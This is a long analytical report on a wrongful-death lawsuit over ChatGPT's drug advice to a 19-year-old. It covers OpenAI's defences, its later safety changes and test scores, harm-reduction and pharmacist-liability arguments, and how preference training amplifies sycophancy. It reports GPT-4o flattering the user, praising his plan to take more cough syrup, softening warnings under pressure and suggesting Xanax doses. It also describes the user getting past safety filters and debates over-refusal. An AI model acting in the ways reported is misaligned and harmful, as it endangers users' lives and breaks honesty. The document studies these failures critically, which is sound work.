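The family's case may now be part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the proceeding concerns claims that GPT-4o is a defective product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the dozen earlier suits from Tech Justice Law and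 its partners have joined it. Nelson's suit is one of that dozen, but the article does not list which ones joined. A similar pause in Nelson's case might explain why the coverage mentions no answer from OpenAI.

The closest preview is OpenAI's response to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT did not cause his death.

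OpenAI also blamed the way he had used the product. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* quotes the company as citing "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also said he had deliberately worked around the safety filters.

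OpenAI has not said that it will argue any of these defences in the Nelson case. The facts are also different, because Nelson was an adult and his family describes his death as an accident.

Still, the argument about terms would carry over easily. SFGATE reports that OpenAI's policies bar people from using ChatGPT for illicit activities or tailored medical advice, and most of the disputed conversations seem to break one rule or the other. It would be much harder to call the use unforeseeable, because the bans suggest OpenAI anticipated it, and the company had written guidance for its models on how to discuss drugs.

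The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Nelson's parents could make the same objection, because someone who asks a question the rules forbid and gets a friendly, detailed answer has little reason to think the rules matter.

In its terms, OpenAI also tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or "as a substitute for professional advice", as quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. If Nelson really told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right", he was relying on it in just the way OpenAI warns against. But few people read the terms, and the answers he relied on were personal and confidently worded.

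OpenAI has also encouraged people to ask ChatGPT about their health. In December 2025, Altman told Jimmy Fallon on television about users who said ChatGPT had helped them find a cure. The next month, in the announcement of ChatGPT Health that Harrison Dupré quotes, OpenAI called health one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, with "hundreds of millions" of people asking about it each week. Nelson died before either statement, so neither can have influenced him, but they make it hard to describe medical questions in general as a use OpenAI did not intend, though the company has a better case on illegal drugs.

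OpenAI makes another defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker in Nelson's case, because ChatGPT's memory held a note that he had a major drug problem, and the person at risk was the user himself.

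OpenAI has also argued that product liability law should not cover ChatGPT at all. This could be the most important issue for the Nelson family, whose complaint includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. Vincent Joralemon, a law and policy specialist at Berkeley, told SFGATE that courts were increasingly willing to let such claims go forward, but that nobody had yet won a "clean plaintiff victory" against an AI company.

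OpenAI's complaint that the published evidence is incomplete is fair. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the Raine family's lawyers had quoted selected parts of Raine's chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked the public to "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out important circumstances. The published excerpts from Nelson's ChatGPT account are also selective and need more context. A count of how often ChatGPT urged him to get help would partly correct this. OpenAI gave such a count for Raine, but its public statements include none for Nelson.

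### Nelson's own part

Nelson was 17 when he first used ChatGPT in April 2023 and 19 when he died. He was 18 by that November, when he asked the first drug question in the published record, so protections for minors would not have helped him during the period in dispute. Many people think adults are entitled to take risks with their own bodies, but being an adult did not make Nelson better at spotting a bad answer about drug interactions.

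He also pressed for answers. SFGATE, whose report is otherwise critical of OpenAI, describes him as manipulating the company's rules to get what he wanted. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because no safeguard can stop every user determined to get past it. But it counts for less if he did not have to push hard, and SFGATE found that it was not difficult to get dangerous information from ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's advice also went beyond his questions. On the last night, he asked whether a small amount of Xanax would ease his nausea, and ChatGPT also told him how much to take.

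ChatGPT often warned him. It refused his early questions, told his friend on 17 May that he was in mortal danger, and cautioned him on the night he died. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably say that he had heard about the risks many times. But good first answers followed by bad later ones are the fault the company admitted to in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, offers an answer that breaks its safety rules. The 17 May conversation about drugs followed much the same course.

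### Is the old version gone?

OpenAI's statement that the version is no longer available is true of ChatGPT. The company first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. However, OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models will remain available to developers through its API, the service that lets other companies build on them. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times while it was available, so the exact version Nelson used in May 2025 may have been replaced before the model was retired.

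OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered what people had liked about it. Neither reason concerned safety. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of users.

Some users were very upset that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people were trying to recreate the model for themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) said that some had become attached to a model known for its "people-pleasing" style. Critics can cite this attachment as evidence that the warmth they blame for Nelson's reliance strongly affected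 other people too. The protesters would answer that they are adults who valued the model and do not want to be protected from it.

OpenAI said that their feedback on GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". A model can be warm without approving of everything, so these changes don't prove that OpenAI brought back the old sycophancy. But the company was trying to keep part of the manner that Nelson's family complains about while telling the public that it had dealt with the risks.

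### What OpenAI changed

The first of the changes came almost three months after Nelson died. OpenAI published its August post on the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI listed emotional reliance and sycophancy among the problems it was working on, and said that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both. It also described a training method called safe completions, which trains a model to give a partial or general answer when the details could be dangerous. That method is more relevant to Nelson's questions than the rest of the post, which is mostly about suicide and other mental health crises.

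OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* then announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released the parental controls in September 2025 and updated GPT-5 in October with help from more than 170 clinicians. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says ChatGPT had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The rerouting should have given some protection to people still using GPT-4o.

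OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) on 7 May 2026, five days before Nelson's family sued. The feature lets an adult name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and reviewers detect that the user could be in trouble. It is the change that best fits someone of Nelson's age, but he would have had to sign up for it. He might well not have, since he hid his drug use from his mother until the last month of his life.

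OpenAI also published a sample of how the new GPT-5 should respond to someone who prefers talking to AI. In it, GPT-5 writes that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". None of the published replies to Nelson contains anything similar. A second sample, written for a frightened user with delusions, ends with "Let's keep talking" and "You are not alone in this conversation", which is close to the "You're never alone" that ChatGPT wrote to Nelson. But this sample also suggests a doctor, a friend and a crisis line, which makes the comforting words much safer.

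### How well the newer models score

The October post has the most useful numbers on emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines roughly as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o and with the 15 August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Estimated drop in undesired answers in real use |
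|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% | about 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% | 65% |

OpenAI produced all these figures, using either its own software or clinicians from its network. It chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad answer is quite open to dispute.

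The improvement looks real but incomplete. A 42% reduction means that for every 100 undesired answers GPT-4o gave in these difficult conversations, the new model still gave about 58. The automated score of 97% is far more impressive, but the two tests used different material and can't be compared directly. Even so, the clinicians' assessment deserves more weight.

The August model's 50% is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's 2026 statement that it has strengthened its safeguards. The statement is probably right, but OpenAI said the same in 2025. It praised the August model that month for "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and although the model may well have been better than GPT-4o, it failed half of a harder test two months later.

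The October scores are also out of date, because OpenAI retired that GPT-5 model on the same day as GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the test, which its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes as a check, graded by language models, for replies that break the company's policies on unhealthy attachment. In the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that the test was now part of its standard review before a release. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.2 scored higher still, but gives no figure.

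In 2026 OpenAI began using tests that come closer to Nelson's situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports tests on mental health conversations in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, and so does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October. Neither card gives emotional reliance or sycophancy its own heading among the safety and health tests, although a broader category may include them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor even when the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. That would have been valuable on Nelson's last night, when a question about nausea was dangerous because of what he had already taken. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The October 2025 figures therefore describe a product that has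 changed several times since.

A perfect score on emotional reliance would not show that OpenAI has fixed what went wrong with Nelson. In the cough syrup conversation he was cheerful, did not say he preferred ChatGPT to people, and showed no sign of psychosis or of wanting to harm himself. A test for emotional reliance, psychosis, or self-harm might have passed a reply that praised his plan to take more. A better test would have a simulated user plan drug use over several hours, object to each warning, and ask for reassurance.

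SFGATE reports that the model Nelson used scored only 32% on the "realistic" conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health tests, and that a more advanced model still scored below 70% on them in August 2025. OpenAI ran HealthBench again for its GPT-6 models and added a separate MentalHealthBench in October 2026. An outside stress test of ChatGPT Health in 2026 collected 960 responses to 60 short patient cases. Harrison Dupré relays the physicians' harsh verdict but gives no error rate. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died in 2026 say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medicine. If that is true, ChatGPT continued to give dangerous personal medical advice after Nelson's case.

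### What a later fix can prove

Nelson's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say in their release on the suit that "nothing has shifted" in OpenAI's business practices. OpenAI has changed how its models behave and how it tests them, so the statement is wrong as a description of the models. But the lawyers' underlying complaint is that OpenAI still puts speed ahead of safety, and improved scores can't disprove that.

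Eight state attorneys general made a related accusation in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say that OpenAI used its safety measures as a façade, and they cite sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to a single argument. No court has ruled on it.

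The critics' best reply to OpenAI is that later improvements to ChatGPT do not show whether it was reasonable to release GPT-4o in 2024. The improvements could even hurt OpenAI's case, because they suggest that a safer ChatGPT was possible. OpenAI can answer that it learned how to build one only by studying what went wrong, and that nobody had good tests for emotional reliance when it released GPT-4o. That answer is plausible for the way ChatGPT spoke to Nelson, but much less so for the drug advice, because an earlier version had refused his drug question in November 2023.

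## The harm-reduction view: he needed honest information and a person

The family's lawyers and OpenAI both treat ChatGPT's November 2023 refusal as the system working properly. People who work in harm reduction are less sure. They think Nelson was right to look for safety information, and that repeated refusals would not have stopped him from using drugs. They also think he needed a person to talk to, and that a chatbot was a poor substitute.

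Harm reduction is a public-health approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to quit first. Its workers hand out clean needles, check drugs for contaminants and distribute naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Much of this is now ordinary medicine in the United States. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026), bioethics student Julia Etkin and Berkeley law specialist Vincent Joralemon point out that addiction doctors' guidelines recommend "education and counseling on safer drug use". No federal law stops a doctor from explaining heroin's dangers, though a doctor who prescribed it would risk prosecution.

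### How ChatGPT borrowed the language

ChatGPT used the language of harm reduction, praising Nelson's "good harm reduction instincts" while endorsing his plan to take more cough syrup next time. PPC Land describes another reply, from 2 May 2025, that offered him two ways to lower his tolerance to kratom and labelled one of them "Taper (Safest)". A drug worker might well discuss cutting down gradually, but the reply also suggested easing the withdrawal with a depressant that US regulators have not approved and that can cause addiction within days.

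Virdi writes that the chatbot copied harm reduction's nonjudgmental manner without its "relational accountability". A worker who gives bad advice will probably see the person again, hear what happened and have to answer for it. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs similarly says that AI cannot feel responsible for what its advice causes and that humans should vet its replies.

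GPT-4o wrote this way to other people too. In July 2025, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked it 12 questions for *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, mostly about the filters people use to remove impurities from crushed tablets before injecting them. It called asking for such information "a smart and empowering step" and told the researchers "You're not alone", almost the words it had used with Nelson, but its first answer also suggested contacting local health services. The researchers used new accounts with no history and did not press it with follow-up questions, so they saw how GPT-4o behaved early in its contact with a user, which is also when Nelson's conversations tended to go best.

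### Hashemi, White and Kellye

Rhana Hashemi, who founded the drug education group Know Drugs and studies adolescent drug use at Stanford, told Virdi that the case shows young people have "a real desire for information to stay safe". She argues that when adults offer only "no use" messages, young people stop trusting them but keep looking for information, without anyone to guide them. She thinks fear and shame in adults' reactions make a chatbot feel like the safer place to ask.

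Nelson fits part of this description. He wanted to avoid an overdose, could find little information, and hid his drug use from his mother for a long time. But the published accounts don't describe the drug education he had at school or what his parents had told him. When he did tell his mother, she went with him to a clinic, so if he had expected anger or shame, he may have been wrong.

Nelson was not unusual in asking AI about drugs. In a survey of 995 people, about a third of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used AI for information about drugs or alcohol, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 32.3% of U.S. Respondents Ages 18 to 29 Used AI* (2026). The survey did not test whether the answers were accurate or changed what anyone did.

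Joshua White founded Fireside Project, a support line for people having psychedelic experiences. He told Virdi that validation "can be an important part of harm reduction" but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human has a sense of which is which. ChatGPT would have been right to tell Nelson that worrying about overdosing was sensible, and this might have made him more willing to hear the rest of what it said. But it was dangerous to tell him that a plan to take more was "solid and smart".

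White also worries about answers that sound definitive when nobody has done the research, which may be the case with kratom. To reply honestly, ChatGPT would have had to tell Nelson that part of the answer was unknown. But White understands why people turn to chatbots, and says someone with extreme social anxiety might find it comforting to talk to a machine.

Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, founder of Rebel Harm Reduction, says that 18 months is "plenty of time to form authentic bonds", and that such a bond with a peer worker could have saved Nelson's life. A peer worker is usually someone who has used drugs and now supports others who do. Over those 18 months, a peer worker might have noticed that Nelson was using more, or that his questions had moved from one drug to several.

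Nobody can test this, and Nelson would first have had to meet such a worker. He already had good friends, and one of them was with him during the emergency of 17 May. Companionship alone did not protect him, though a trained worker would have known more than a friend about what to look for. Kellye, White and Hashemi run the kinds of service they recommend, which gives them experience but also a reason to think well of those services.

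Kellye also calls it a misconception that harm reduction workers "can safely give people dosing advice", or that their job is to talk people out of using drugs. The published interview doesn't explain why dosing advice is unsafe, but it is probably because a worker rarely knows how strong a product is, what else the person has taken or how well their body will tolerate it. Virdi reports that Nelson may have been using 7-OH on his last night. 7-OH is derived from kratom but is more potent, so dosing advice about one could be badly wrong for the other.

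A worker who followed Kellye's rule would also have declined to answer Nelson's first question, about how much kratom would give him a strong high. But the worker would presumably have kept talking to him, whereas his conversation with ChatGPT in November 2023 ended within seconds.

### Pharmacists as a model

A legal version of the harm-reduction argument compares chatbots to pharmacists, who also advise people who are going to take a drug anyway. American courts have spent decades deciding what pharmacists owe their customers, and supporters of the comparison think a company whose chatbot gives the same kind of advice should have the same duties.

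In Happel v. Wal-Mart (2002), a pharmacy's computer had a record of a customer's allergy and flagged her prescription, but the pharmacist overrode the alert and told neither her nor her doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information has a duty to warn. In Nelson's case, the closest equivalent to the allergy record is the note about his drug problem that ChatGPT's memory stored in June 2024.

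The duty can also grow over time. In Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer keeps coming back unreasonably early. One early refill might mean nothing, but repeated early refills are hard to ignore. By this reasoning, ChatGPT should have become more careful as Nelson's questions accumulated over 18 months, but on the published evidence it became less careful.

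In Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy (2002), CVS gave a customer a short list of side effects for trazodone, an antidepressant, and left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that takes on warning customers has to do it properly, and it upheld the customer's $357,000 verdict. A partial warning can be worse than none because the reader assumes someone has weighed the danger and judged the rest to be safe. Of the three cases, this one fits Nelson's best, since ChatGPT warned him about mixing kratom and Xanax and then suggested Xanax anyway.

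Supporters of the pharmacist model have also described how ChatGPT should have answered his last question, about Xanax and nausea. They say it should have declined to suggest any amount and explained that the two drugs strengthen each other's effects, including on breathing, and that nausea could itself be a sign that he needed medical help. It should then have given him the numbers for poison control and a treatment helpline, and told him that it was an AI and could not assess his condition, all without scolding him.

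This is a much better answer than the one he got, but a person would probably also have asked him whether he had been drinking and whether anyone was with him.

The comparison has legal weaknesses. None of these rulings binds a court in California, and all three concern licensed professionals dispensing prescribed medicines. A pharmacist can also check the date of the last refill, while ChatGPT had only what Nelson had typed. Etkin and Joralemon write that no court has yet defined reasonable care for an AI system, and that chatbots lack the legal protections that cover needle exchanges and poison control centres.

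Noticing a pattern in someone's drug use also raises a privacy problem, because the company has to keep a record of it. The Petrie-Flom Center article warns that tracking individuals could discourage them from seeking help. This objection is weaker in Nelson's case because ChatGPT was already storing the information and using it for other purposes.

The pharmacist model also allows refusal. The Indiana court required the pharmacist to say no, but the model rules out turning the customer away without offering anything else.

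### Whether answering works better than refusing

Most of the evidence for harm reduction comes from services that people run, such as needle exchanges and naloxone programmes. It may not apply to a chatbot, because advice helps only if it is correct and the person acts on it, whereas a clean needle prevents infection whatever the worker says.

No published study appears to have compared what happens to people when a chatbot refuses a drug question and when it gives a harm-reduction answer. The most recent research scores the answers instead. Choo and colleagues marked four chatbots against advice from established services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, GPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. DeepSeek and Llama both refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek also described filters as unreliable and unsafe, although they reduce infections, so a chatbot's cautious-sounding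 answer can mislead someone into taking a bigger risk.

Answering also has risks. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions of the kind people who use drugs ask.

| Type of question | How the models did without reference material |
|---|---|
| Is this safe, yes or no? | Ten of the 11 gave the right answer 82% to 89% of the time; the other managed 59% |
| Amounts and timings | Accuracy often fell below 60% |
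| Risks of combining drugs | They tended to overstate the risk but sometimes badly understated it |

When the models could consult trusted harm-reduction material, they no longer made the worst mistakes about drug combinations, but they understated the risk in more cases overall. The tests included a smaller relative of GPT-4o but not GPT-4o itself. Newer models probably do better, but these were roughly the systems available when Nelson was asking, and the results support Kellye's rule about dosing. Even a chatbot designed to answer every question honestly in 2025 would have given many people wrong dosing numbers.

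Dr Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health found a similar mixture in a 2024 study of AI answers to questions from online recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and high in quality, but some answers endorsed stopping a drug at home when that needed medical supervision, and others gave wrong helpline numbers. Curtis told Filter that the danger is answers that sound compassionate and well informed but contain critical errors.

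Nelson's history gives some support to the claim that refusal would not have been enough. ChatGPT saved the note about his serious drug problem to its memory on 3 June 2024, three weeks after GPT-4o came out and less than two months after a documented refusal. If the note was accurate, his problem had probably become serious while ChatGPT was still refusing to answer at least some of his questions. The refusals did not stop him, but there is no sign that they made things worse, and nobody has reported where else he looked for answers.

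A refusal would also have been safer than several of the replies he later received, including one in which ChatGPT told him that his blurred vision was normal. Harm-reduction advocates are right that a good answer could have helped him more than a refusal, but the alternative to a refusal was often a bad answer.

### The demand for fixed refusals

The lawsuit takes the opposite view and demands fixed refusals to questions about illicit drugs. Etkin and Joralemon call a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions "an abdication" that sends people to less reliable sources. They want developers to train models to distinguish people who want to be safe from people who want help using drugs.

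Nelson would have been very hard to sort because he asked, in the same message, how to get a strong high and how to avoid an overdose. It would be easier to sort answers by their content. A chatbot would explain drug interactions and danger signs to anyone but give nobody an amount for recreational use, which is also closer to what Kellye describes.

A rule about illicit drugs might also have left out much of what Nelson took. Pharmacies sell cough syrup without a prescription, shops sell kratom as a supplement, and doctors prescribe Xanax. Unless the rule covered any drug used to get high, ChatGPT could have followed it and still answered many of his questions.

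The family demands that ChatGPT end conversations during medical crises, but ChatGPT's urgent warning to Nelson's friend on 17 May was one of the best replies in the published record. An automatic cut-off would have to give emergency advice first, or it could leave a frightened friend without guidance.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) describes an attempt to make refusals more helpful by training models to acknowledge what a person needs, explain why they cannot fully help and suggest something else. The training improved refusals by up to 28% on the researchers' criteria, which measure the wording and not what people do next. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, found that users experienced them as "a rupture within a relationship" that the chatbot had built up. The study was not about drugs, but it suggests that a sudden fixed refusal from a chatbot that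 had told Nelson "love you too" might have felt like rejection. The same refusal from a more reserved chatbot might have bothered him less.

The two sides agree more about the last night than about the first question. In Tech Justice Law's release, Turner-Scott complains that ChatGPT "did not actively encourage him to seek help", and a harm-reduction worker would say the same. Both would have wanted it to withhold amounts and send him to a person. They disagree about whether, in November 2023, it should also have told an 18-year-old something useful about the risks of kratom.

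A few charities have built chatbots that try to do this. Drugbot, from the British charity Cranstoun, steers people towards human help if it detects signs of overdose risk. Cranstoun's Paige Hoe calls it "the doorway, not the destination". TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* reports that the charity tested it with more than 20,000 messages and limited it to chosen sources, although these include Wikipedia. Neither article gives evidence on whether Drugbot reduces harm to its users.

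Drugbot worked only in the UK when TalkingDrugs described it, so it was probably no use to Nelson. He might not have chosen it anyway, because he already had ChatGPT open for his homework, and using a separate service for drug users would have required him to think of himself as one.

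## Why ChatGPT agreed with him

In November 2023 ChatGPT refused to discuss kratom with Nelson. By May 2025 it was praising his plan to take more cough syrup. It had started answering his drug questions, and it had also started approving of what he planned to do. Critics blame sycophancy for both changes, but OpenAI could have caused the first just by relaxing its rules on refusals. The approval needs another explanation, and a good one is the way companies train chatbots.

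### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it may continue a question with an answer, another question or an insult, so companies train it further to behave like an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains ChatGPT's model on good answers that people or other models have written. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

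Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so companies get many of their scores from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. The standard formula linking scores to choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, people should pick each answer half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points about 88%. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

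The reward model only predicts which answers people will choose. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, those answers get high scores whether or not they are true.

This example and its numbers are invented. Someone who has mixed two drugs asks whether an odd symptom is normal. The cautionary answer is that the symptom could be a sign of danger and the person should call poison control, while the reassuring answer is that it is normal and will pass. The company scores both answers with its reward model, then adds the share of users who press the thumbs-up button as a second signal.

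| | Cautionary answer | Reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of users who press thumbs-up | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total, with the thumbs-up share multiplied by 3 | 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 | 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.7 |

By the reward model's score alone, the cautionary answer leads by a full point. Adding the thumbs-up signal puts the reassuring answer ahead by half a point, even though the cautionary answer still gets credit for being right. The cautionary answer would have stayed ahead at any multiplier below 2, so a modest change in how the scores are combined can reverse the order of two answers.

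The harder the company trains the chatbot on the score, the more its behaviour shifts. In an idealised version of this training, the odds of one answer over the other change by a factor of e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of the training and the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the model starts out giving the reassuring answer 20% of the time and β is 2, training on the original score would cut that to about 3%. Training on the combined score would raise it to about 40%, or to 65% if β were doubled.

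In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in general for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They divided the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for the agreeing answers, where r is an answer's score and β is larger for heavier training. With light training, this depends on which group has the higher average score. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. If the model almost never agreed with the belief before training, there is little agreement to amplify.

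They also tested real, publicly available reward models on factual questions. They added a user's wrong suggestion to each question, then generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these questions it favoured the truth. However, the questions were closer to trivia than to drug advice, and they didn't test OpenAI's own reward models.

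Shapira and his co-authors conjecture that people may favour an agreeing answer because they share the mistaken belief. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as is always the case with a thumbs-up button. A paid rater comparing the two answers about the symptom has no personal reason to want good news, but the user does. Shapira's team did not test this.

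As a remedy, they propose subtracting points from answers that endorse a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of half a point would bring the reassuring answer back to 20%. But the company would need software that reliably recognises false reassurance, which is difficult when the reassurance lies mainly in the answer's tone or what it leaves out.

A commercial motive is still possible. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

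### The update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake publicly about five weeks before Nelson died, when it released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

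OpenAI said the model flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among the safety concerns. The company published this on 2 May, while Nelson was still alive and using ChatGPT.

OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

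Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, thought the biggest failure was letting those results overrule the expert testers. The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on that approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in wide use for only four or five days.

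None of the dated exchanges in the published record took place between the April update's release and its rollback, so the update alone can't explain them. ChatGPT softened its warning about Xanax and cannabis on 3 February, 80 days before the release began. The conversation that started as an emergency took place on 17 May, 18 days after the rollback should have finished. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave the cough-syrup advice on 26 May. Nelson died on 31 May.

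The cough-syrup date is slightly less certain than the others because it assumes that SFGATE's undated night is the one that the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, dates to 26 May. Both accounts describe very similar advice about the same product. If they are different conversations, SFGATE's could in principle have taken place in late April.

The rollback also may not have returned Nelson to a model free of the problem. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something the company already used to teach its models, and said its mistake was to focus too much on short-term feedback. Its second account called the thumbs data an additional signal introduced with the update, and Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used it this way before. If the first account is right, the restored version had also been trained on this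 feedback, but with less weight on it. The second account also implies that the model had some underlying tendency to flatter, because it says the main signal had been holding sycophancy in check.

The "overly supportive but disingenuous" line that the family's lawyers quote comes from the first account, so OpenAI was describing the withdrawn update, not the version Nelson used in May.

### What the Model Spec asked for

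The complaint offers another explanation, which is that ChatGPT was following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, the family's lawyers blame a passage in it that instructed the model to inform people about drugs without influencing them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) does contain that instruction, under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model should inform, not influence, "while making the user feel heard and their opinions respected". But the document's example is someone who regularly uses fentanyl and asks whether this is bad. The approved answer explains the danger of overdose and addiction, suggests treatment, and recommends a healthcare provider or a support group. The rejected answer also explains the danger, but opens with an apology for being unable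 to "in good conscience" endorse fentanyl use.

Together, the instruction and its example call for a warning and a referral without moral disapproval, much as a harm-reduction worker might give. They do not support praising a plan to take more. Under the same document, the model was supposed to avoid facilitating illegal activity, and to give information on medical topics but not advice that only a professional should give. Several of the replies Nelson received broke at least one of these rules.

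Another example in the same section helps the lawyers more. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model first explains politely that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the user repeats the claim, the approved reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI was teaching the model to drop a correct point after one objection. This does little harm when the subject is the shape of the Earth, but it is dangerous when someone objects to a warning about drugs.

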